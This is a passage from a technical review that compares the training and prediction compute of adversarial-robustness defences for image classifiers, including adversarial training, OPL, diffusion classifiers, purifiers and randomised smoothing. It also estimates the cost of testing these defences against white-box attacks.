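where N is the number of weights and D the number of images processed. The usual rule for language models is 6 × N × D, with D counting tokens. The larger constant makes sense. The attack multiplies the cost by nine, and a convolution applies each weight at many positions in the image, about 145 on average in a Wide ResNet. Multiplying 6 by 9 and 145 gives 7,830.

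The best network has about 366 million weights and sorts tiny pictures into ten classes. The formula gives 1.43 × 10²¹ FLOPs for training it, about a 28th of what Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for Llama, a language model with 6.7 billion weights. At the processor speed they assume elsewhere in the paper, the training would take a single H100, a leading data-centre GPU of the time, about 39 days, though real training runs more slowly.

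Dividing training compute better between network size and number of images helps somewhat. When the synthetic images are good, the two should grow at about the same rate. The previous record holder had 267 million weights and reached 70.69% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. With the same amount of training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.59%. But further gains soon require vastly more compute. They estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked images would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, some 700 million times as many as their best network took.

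Good results don't always need that much training. Huang and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 72.03% robust accuracy, for 2,000 epochs. They report about two minutes per CIFAR epoch on four H100s, or roughly 270 GPU-hours for the full run.

### What the alternatives report

The amount of training required has been measured for only a few of the alternatives. The table lists the available figures with each defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, both as first reported and after stronger tests.

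| Method | Training cost | Reported accuracy | After stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues (adversarial training) | 1.43 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 73.71% | – |
| Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL) | 3.99 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 76.63% | At most 70.59% |
| AKOrN | 1.19 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 64.98% | – |
| "Ensemble everything everywhere" | 100 to 1,000 times less (claimed) | 71.88%, three networks | 10.9%, one network |
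| Frozen diffusion features, attention head | 20 epochs for a small head | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues' hybrid | Not measured | Over 80%, budget unclear | – |

Habibi and colleagues say in their appendix that training OPL takes 358 times less compute than training the leading models, though they caution that the methods differ in architecture, data and testing. Skipping the attacks accounts for only a factor of nine. Another factor of 12.5 comes from processing fewer images, about 40 million instead of the adversarially trained network's 500 million, and the remaining factor of about 3.2 comes mainly from using a smaller network. Adversarial training can also use a smaller network and fewer images, with some loss of robustness.

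Zhao and colleagues say their hybrid has "inherent efficiency advantages" because it trains only on clean images, but they acknowledge that they did not compare training times. Their description of the training is also too ambiguous to estimate the saving reliably. They trained the generative part for "350 total training iterations" with batches of 150. If an iteration is one batch, the model processed 52,500 images, just over one pass through CIFAR-10. If it is an epoch, the model processed 17.5 million images.

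Yagoda and colleagues describe the compute needed for their frozen diffusion features as minimal, and training a small head for 20 epochs does take little. But when Huang and colleagues averaged gradients over the random noise, one attention head's accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. They also adversarially trained a whole diffusion encoder with a classifier on top, which reached 55.76% and took 1.35 times as long per epoch as their own method, which reached 57.71% with a Wide ResNet.

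### Costs outside the reported training

Whether to count pretraining depends on the question. Someone who downloads a pretrained network only has to run the extra training, but a claim that one approach needs less computation than another should include all the computation each approach depends on, including pretraining.

Most of the computation behind "Ensemble everything everywhere" went into pretraining the network that Fort and Lakshminarayanan downloaded, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. That network needs about 11.3 billion multiply-adds to process an image, or roughly 68 billion FLOPs per image for a training update. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, the longer of the paper's two schedules, therefore takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and three such runs take 2 × 10¹⁷. An ordinary 90-epoch training run on ImageNet's 1.28 million images takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, some 40 times as much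 as the three fine-tuning runs together.

Compared with 1.43 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the defence takes about 7,000 times less compute without the pretraining and 175 times less with it. Stanislav Fort's claim of 100 to 1,000 times less compute is therefore reasonable as a count of operations. But it is not a sound comparison of defences, because the attack by Zhang and colleagues removed most of the robustness. Adversarially training a Wide ResNet to 55% robust accuracy takes less than half the compute of the ImageNet pretraining alone.

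Fort and Lakshminarayanan also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to show that pretraining wasn't responsible for the robustness. Training took 500 epochs, and clean accuracy was lower, at 76.94%. They reported 64.06% robust accuracy, but only 44.53% during the attack itself.

The figure of 1.43 × 10²¹ FLOPs for adversarial training is also incomplete. It covers training the classifier, but not training the diffusion model that made its images or generating those images. Bartoldson and colleagues' best generator used 20 denoising steps per image, so 300 million images take six billion steps. Other researchers can reuse the images, as Huang and colleagues did with a set of 50 million. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues also started from large pretrained networks, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan did.

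Diffusion classifiers and purifiers need a diffusion model, but so does adversarial training on synthetic data, so the compute used to train that model roughly cancels out. Huang and colleagues used a single CIFAR-10 diffusion model for both the synthetic images and the additional training signal. Diffusion defences still save the compute needed to generate the images and train a classifier on attacked versions of them. When the models already exist, a defence may need no training at all, as with the smoothed ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues assembled from existing parts. Compared with adversarial training without synthetic data, however, diffusion defences have an extra model to train.

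An ensemble multiplies the training compute by its number of members. Training ten ordinary networks takes about as much compute as training one network with a ten-step attack, and methods such as GAL and PARL need more per member because they differentiate gradients. JEM saves little or no compute per update, because its training has an inner loop much like PGD's.

Published compute figures also usually leave out failed and exploratory runs. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²² FLOPs for their whole study, at least seven times the compute used for the final network. OPL may also need to be trained more than once, because its robustness can vary widely between runs with the same listed settings.

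### OPL's saving at equal robustness

The factor of 358 comes from comparing OPL with a network that has 73.71% robust accuracy. OPL's accuracy under the transfer attack was only 70.59%, so the right comparison is with an adversarially trained network at about that level.

The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues gives an estimate of the compute needed to train such a network. The table lists these estimates for Wide ResNets with published results under AutoAttack. The last column divides each estimate by OPL's 3.99 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

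| Weights | Images processed | Training FLOPs | Robust accuracy | Cost relative to OPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 million | 10 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 55.27% | 0.9 |
| 37 million | 20 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁸ | 63.35% | 1.4 |
| 37 million | 120 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 67.31% | 8.6 |
| 267 million | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.69% | 52 |
| 366 million | 500 million | 1.43 × 10²¹ | 73.71% | 358 |

At 70.59%, OPL reduces training computation by a factor of about 52 instead of 358. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the 70.69% network with 20% less computation, which lowers the factor to about 42. Including the computation used to generate the synthetic images would raise it again. A factor of 42 would still be a large saving, but OPL's clean accuracy is about six points lower than the 70.69% network's.

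However, OPL's robust accuracy of 70.59% is only an upper limit. If a stronger attack reduced it to 63%, nearly all of the saving would disappear, since adversarial training could match it with about 1.4 times as much training. At 55% there would be no saving. The saving shrinks this quickly because the last few points of robust accuracy require by far the most adversarial training.

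## What do these defences cost at each prediction?

An adversarially trained network classifies an image in one forward pass, like an ordinary network. Most of the alternatives need less computation for training but more for each prediction. On CIFAR-10, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) takes about 140 times as long per image as a large adversarially trained network, so the extra computation cancels its saving in training after roughly 19 million predictions. Attacking slow defences also takes more computation, so researchers have tested them less thoroughly.

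### Network evaluations per image

Counting network evaluations per prediction is a simple way to compare the defences. K is the number of classes and T is the number of noise levels.

| Defence | Evaluations per image | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network, JEM, LipNeXt | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble of M networks | M | 3 in most tests, 104 for Qian's MNIST classifier |
| Purification | One per denoising step, plus the classifier | 101 to 126 for DiffPure |
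| Randomised smoothing | One per noisy copy, or two with a separate denoiser | 100 for a rough vote, 10,000 or more for a large radius |
| Diffusion classifier | K × T | 10,000 with 10 classes and 1,000 noise levels |
| Noised diffusion classifier, with certificate | Copies × K × T | 100 million |

These evaluations differ in size and in how well they run in parallel. With enough processors, a smoothed classifier can process all its noisy copies at once, and a diffusion classifier can process all its noise levels at once. A purifier has to finish each denoising step before it starts the next, so extra processors don't shorten the wait for a single image.

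For smoothing, the number of copies depends on how large a radius the user wants to prove. If all n copies get the same label, the usual error rate of 0.001 allows the software to conclude only that the true share of votes is above 0.001^(1/n). With noise of σ = 0.25, this limits the certified radius:

| Noisy copies | Guaranteed share of votes | Largest possible ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
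| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |

The last tenfold increase in computation adds only 0.15 to the radius. For their certified diffusion classifier, Chen and colleagues used 10,000 copies per CIFAR-10 image, where earlier work had used 100,000. With ten classes, that makes 10 million evaluations per image at 100 noise levels and 100 million at 1,000. (The paper prints totals ten times higher, which don't follow from its own formula.)

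### Measured times

In the appendix to the RDC paper, Chen and colleagues timed several CIFAR-10 defences on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020. N is the number of rounds of likelihood maximisation (the preprocessing step), normally five.

| Defence | Evaluations | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained Wide ResNet | 1 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood maximisation, ordinary network | N + 1 | 0.10 |
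| DiffPure, 100 steps | 101 | 0.60 |
| DiffPure, 125 steps | 126 | 0.72 |
| RDC, all classes at once | N + T | 1.43 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | K × T | 9.76 |
| RDC, one class at a time | N + K × T | 9.86 |
| SBGC | 30 × K × T | 15.78 |

SBGC, the slowest method, had no robustness at all, so a high cost is no sign of a strong defence.

Purification is much slower on large photographs. Räber and colleagues report that Lee and Kim's purifier takes more than an hour to process 100 ImageNet images on the same type of card. The ResNet-50 that labels them takes half a second, so purification makes prediction over 7,200 times slower. The compression model CRDR, one of the purifiers that use no randomness, takes 1.5 seconds for 100 images and makes prediction only four times slower.

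### Making a diffusion classifier faster

A standard diffusion model predicts the noise for one class at a time. Chen and colleagues widened its last layer to predict the noise for every class at once, a design they call multi-head diffusion. On CIFAR-10, the layer produces 30 numbers per pixel instead of three, and the number of evaluations falls from K × T to T. In practice, this made the classification step about seven times faster.

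When trained with the usual noise-prediction loss, the model with the new layer classified only 60% of clean images correctly, because all its classes shared the same internal features and their predictions were almost identical. Chen and colleagues solved this by training the model for 100 epochs to copy the original model's prediction for each class. The faster RDC has slightly higher clean accuracy than the version that scores classes separately, but somewhat lower accuracy under attack.

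Their follow-up paper on certificates keeps the original diffusion model and reduces the number of noise levels instead. Some random noise patterns are easier to predict than others, whatever the class. If "cat" happens to get an easy pattern and "dog" a hard one, "cat" has an unfair advantage. Chen and colleagues therefore use the same noisy image for every class. If each class's error has variance v and the errors of two classes have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

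2v(1 − ρ).

With separate noise, the correlation ρ is zero. If sharing the noise raises ρ to 0.99, the variance falls by a factor of 100, so the comparison needs only a hundredth as many samples for the same precision. With shared noise, eight noise levels were enough to keep clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The certificates needed more computation. Reducing the number of noise levels from 1,000 to 100 cut the method's computation to a tenth, but it also lowered certified accuracy from 82.2% to 80.7% at a radius of 0.25 and from 54.5% to 50.8% at a radius of 0.75.

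With many classes, it also helps to drop the unlikely ones early. The "sift-and-refine" method in the follow-up does this in two stages:

1. Measure every remaining class's error at a few noise levels. After each level, drop any class whose error exceeds the lowest by more than a fixed threshold.
2. Measure the survivors' errors at many more noise levels, and choose the class with the lowest total.

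Without sift-and-refine, certifying one ImageNet picture, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, would take about 100 million evaluations, or 3 million seconds (35 days) on an RTX 3090. Sift-and-refine cuts this to about 100,000 seconds (28 hours). Chen and colleagues report an overall 1,000-fold reduction on ImageNet, but these timings show a 30-fold reduction, or 300-fold if the tenfold cut in noise levels is included. They acknowledge that the method still needs so much computation that it is mainly of theoretical interest.

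Alexander Li and colleagues had introduced a simpler form of pruning in 2023. It takes 25 noise samples for every class, keeps the best five classes, and takes 250 samples for each of those. With 1,000 classes, the total is

1,000 × 25 + 5 × 250 = 26,250 evaluations,

compared with 250,000 for taking 250 samples of every class. The first stage accounts for 95% of the remaining work, so a more selective second stage would hardly help.

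*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) tested this procedure on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes. Accuracy was 86.32% with the first stage alone. Adding the second stage raised it to 90.30% and required 45% more computation. The paper's operation counts imply that the 250 samples include the first 25, which would lower the total for 1,000 classes slightly, to 26,125.

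Using faster image generators has not made classification faster. MeanFlow, which is designed to generate an image in a single step, had only 50.30% accuracy in the same test with 25 samples per class.

These speed-ups may also weaken a defence. In the RDC experiments, using fewer noise levels hardly changed clean accuracy but significantly lowered accuracy under attack. Neither the sift-and-refine results nor the ImageNet-100 tests include attacks on a pruned classifier. Pruning gives the attacker an easier target, because once the attacker pushes the correct class out of the shortlist, the more careful second stage can't restore it. Certificates don't have this problem, because they count the votes of the complete classifier, including the pruning step.

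### An autoregressive classifier

A diffusion model needs many evaluations per class because it can only estimate a bound on an image's probability. An autoregressive model computes the probability directly. It turns the image into a sequence of tokens r₁, r₂, …, each standing for a small piece of visual information, and predicts each from the earlier ones:

log p(x | y) = Σ log p(r_i | r₁, …, r_{i−1}, y).

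The model can compute the whole sum with a single evaluation per class, because it already has all the tokens of the image it is classifying. It has to produce tokens in order only when generating an image.

Chen and colleagues at Purdue University built a classifier called A-VARC+ on a model that represents an image at progressively finer scales. The first five scales use only 55 of the 680 tokens, so a rough comparison takes little compute. A-VARC+ scores all 100 classes on the first six scales and keeps the ten best. It scores those ten on all the tokens and keeps three, then chooses among them using three slightly noisy versions of the image's features.

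| ImageNet-100 classifier | Accuracy | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.90% | 4.1 |
| A-VARC+ | 89.32% | 4,649 |
| Autoregressive model, no pruning or fine-tuning | 83.30% | 14,105 |
| Diffusion classifier, two stages | 90.30% | 415,056 |

A-VARC+ needs 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier, but still over 1,100 times more than the ResNet-50. Using a bigger model does not fix the lower accuracy. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 83.30% with the smallest autoregressive model to 64.96% with the largest.

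Chen and colleagues tested A-VARC+ on natural shifts, such as sketches of the same objects, but not against adversarial attacks. On sketches, it had 34.0% accuracy, compared with 45.5% for the ResNet-50 and 53.7% for the diffusion classifier. They suggest that the diffusion classifier does better on sketches because it learns to remove noise, which the autoregressive model never does. If the diffusion classifier's resistance to attacks has the same source, A-VARC+ won't share it. Adding a little noise to the image's features also changed 69% of the tokens, although the reconstructed picture looked almost the same. An attacker might be able to exploit that instability.

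### When is the saving in training used up?

Generative classifiers can be cheap to train. Li and colleagues, who tested them on natural shifts, trained each of theirs on a single GPU in two to three days, but they call the cost of prediction "currently impractically high". The break-even point is

number of predictions = training computation saved / extra computation per prediction.

RDC can be compared with the adversarially trained Wide ResNet in the timing table, which has 267 million weights and 70.69% robust accuracy. Let one unit be a forward pass of that network. Adversarial training with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss takes 27 units per image, and this network processed 100 million images, for a total of 2.7 billion units. RDC takes 1.43 seconds per image and the network 0.01, so each RDC prediction costs about 143 units, or 142 more than the network's. The saving therefore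 lasts for

2.7 billion / 142 ≈ 19 million predictions.

A service that classifies one image per second would reach this number in about seven months, and a camera that produces 30 images per second would reach it in a week. RDC would need 43 such graphics cards to keep up with the camera. The version that scores one class at a time breaks even sooner, after 2.7 million predictions.

This is a rough estimate. The published time of 0.01 seconds is rounded, so the break-even point could be anywhere from about 10 to 29 million. The calculation also assumes that running time is proportional to computation. It leaves out the 100 epochs of training for multi-head diffusion and the computation required to produce the original diffusion model, which both approaches need.

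The bigger uncertainty is how robust RDC is. If a stronger attack lowered its accuracy, the fair comparison would be with a network that takes much less compute to train. The table gives the same calculation for other adversarially trained Wide ResNets, assuming that the compute for a forward pass is roughly proportional to the number of weights.

| Robust accuracy of the network | Training, in units | RDC breaks even after |
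|---|---|---|
| 73.71% | 18.5 billion | 130 million predictions |
| 70.69% | 2.7 billion | 19 million |
| 63.35% | 75 million | 520,000 |
| 55.27% | 47 million | 330,000 |

### The cost of a thorough test

A white-box attack runs the defence many times for each image, which multiplies the cost of a prediction. When Chen and colleagues attacked DiffPure, they used 200 PGD steps and averaged ten random runs at each step. A run takes 0.60 seconds without gradients. Computing the gradient roughly doubles this, and recomputing the denoising steps to save memory makes it about three times as long. The attack therefore takes roughly

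200 × 10 × 3 × 0.60 = 3,600 seconds,

or an hour per image. The 512 images in their test would take one card three weeks, and the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would take almost 14 months. The same 200 steps against the adversarially trained network, which needs no averaging, take about four seconds per image, or 11 hours for the full set.

Even ten runs per step was a compromise, because Chen and colleagues' measurements of how much DiffPure's gradients vary suggested averaging 640 runs, which would take 64 hours per image.

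Memory also limits attacks that use exact gradients, because they normally have to store the intermediate results that a prediction can discard as it goes. Chen and colleagues moved their exact-gradient tests of RDC to an A40 card with 48 gigabytes of memory, but even that was enough for only one of the five rounds of likelihood maximisation.

Räber and colleagues had similar trouble with Lee and Kim's purifier. They trained a smaller network to imitate the purifier, then used the smaller network's gradients to attack 100 ImageNet images at 8/255. The experiment took about 2,000 GPU-hours, much of it spent generating training examples for the imitation. The attack failed completely, with 69% accuracy under attack and 68% without.

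In their second attempt, Räber and colleagues used exact gradients to attack a weakened version of the purifier with only nine denoising steps. Two A100s (data-centre processors) took two days to attack 64 images. The attack succeeded, and they estimate that it reduced accuracy to about 20%. At 16 images per processor per day, one A100 would need more than eight years to attack ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

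Small samples make the results imprecise. RDC's CIFAR-100 test used 128 images, which gives a standard error of more than four percentage points. Some checks used even fewer. Chen and colleagues used 64 images to test whether averaging gradients would strengthen the attack on RDC, trying 1, 5 and 10 gradients per step. Accuracy was 68.75% each time, but a sample this small could easily miss a real drop of three or four points.

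Weak attacks are a more serious problem, because they always make a defence look better than it is. At 8/255, CRDR kept 24.36% accuracy after ten PGD steps but only 6.46% after 400. Räber and colleagues could run 400 steps because CRDR is fast. A slow defence is harder to test, and can rank above a fast one for that reason alone. Their comparison with diffusion purifiers uses ten steps at 4/255, where CRDR kept 35.88% and Lee and Kim's purifier 42.15%. With 400 steps CRDR fell to 19.22%, and nobody has run the same test on the purifier.

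Researchers can reduce the computation by attacking a similar but faster defence and testing the resulting images on the original, as Wang and colleagues did with their three-step purifier. This works better for breaking a defence than for confirming that it is robust.

Researchers need hundreds or thousands of attacked images to test a defence, while someone trying to get a picture past a filter needs only one. If each image takes an hour of computing to attack, a full test is impractical, even though a real attacker could easily spend that hour on a single picture.
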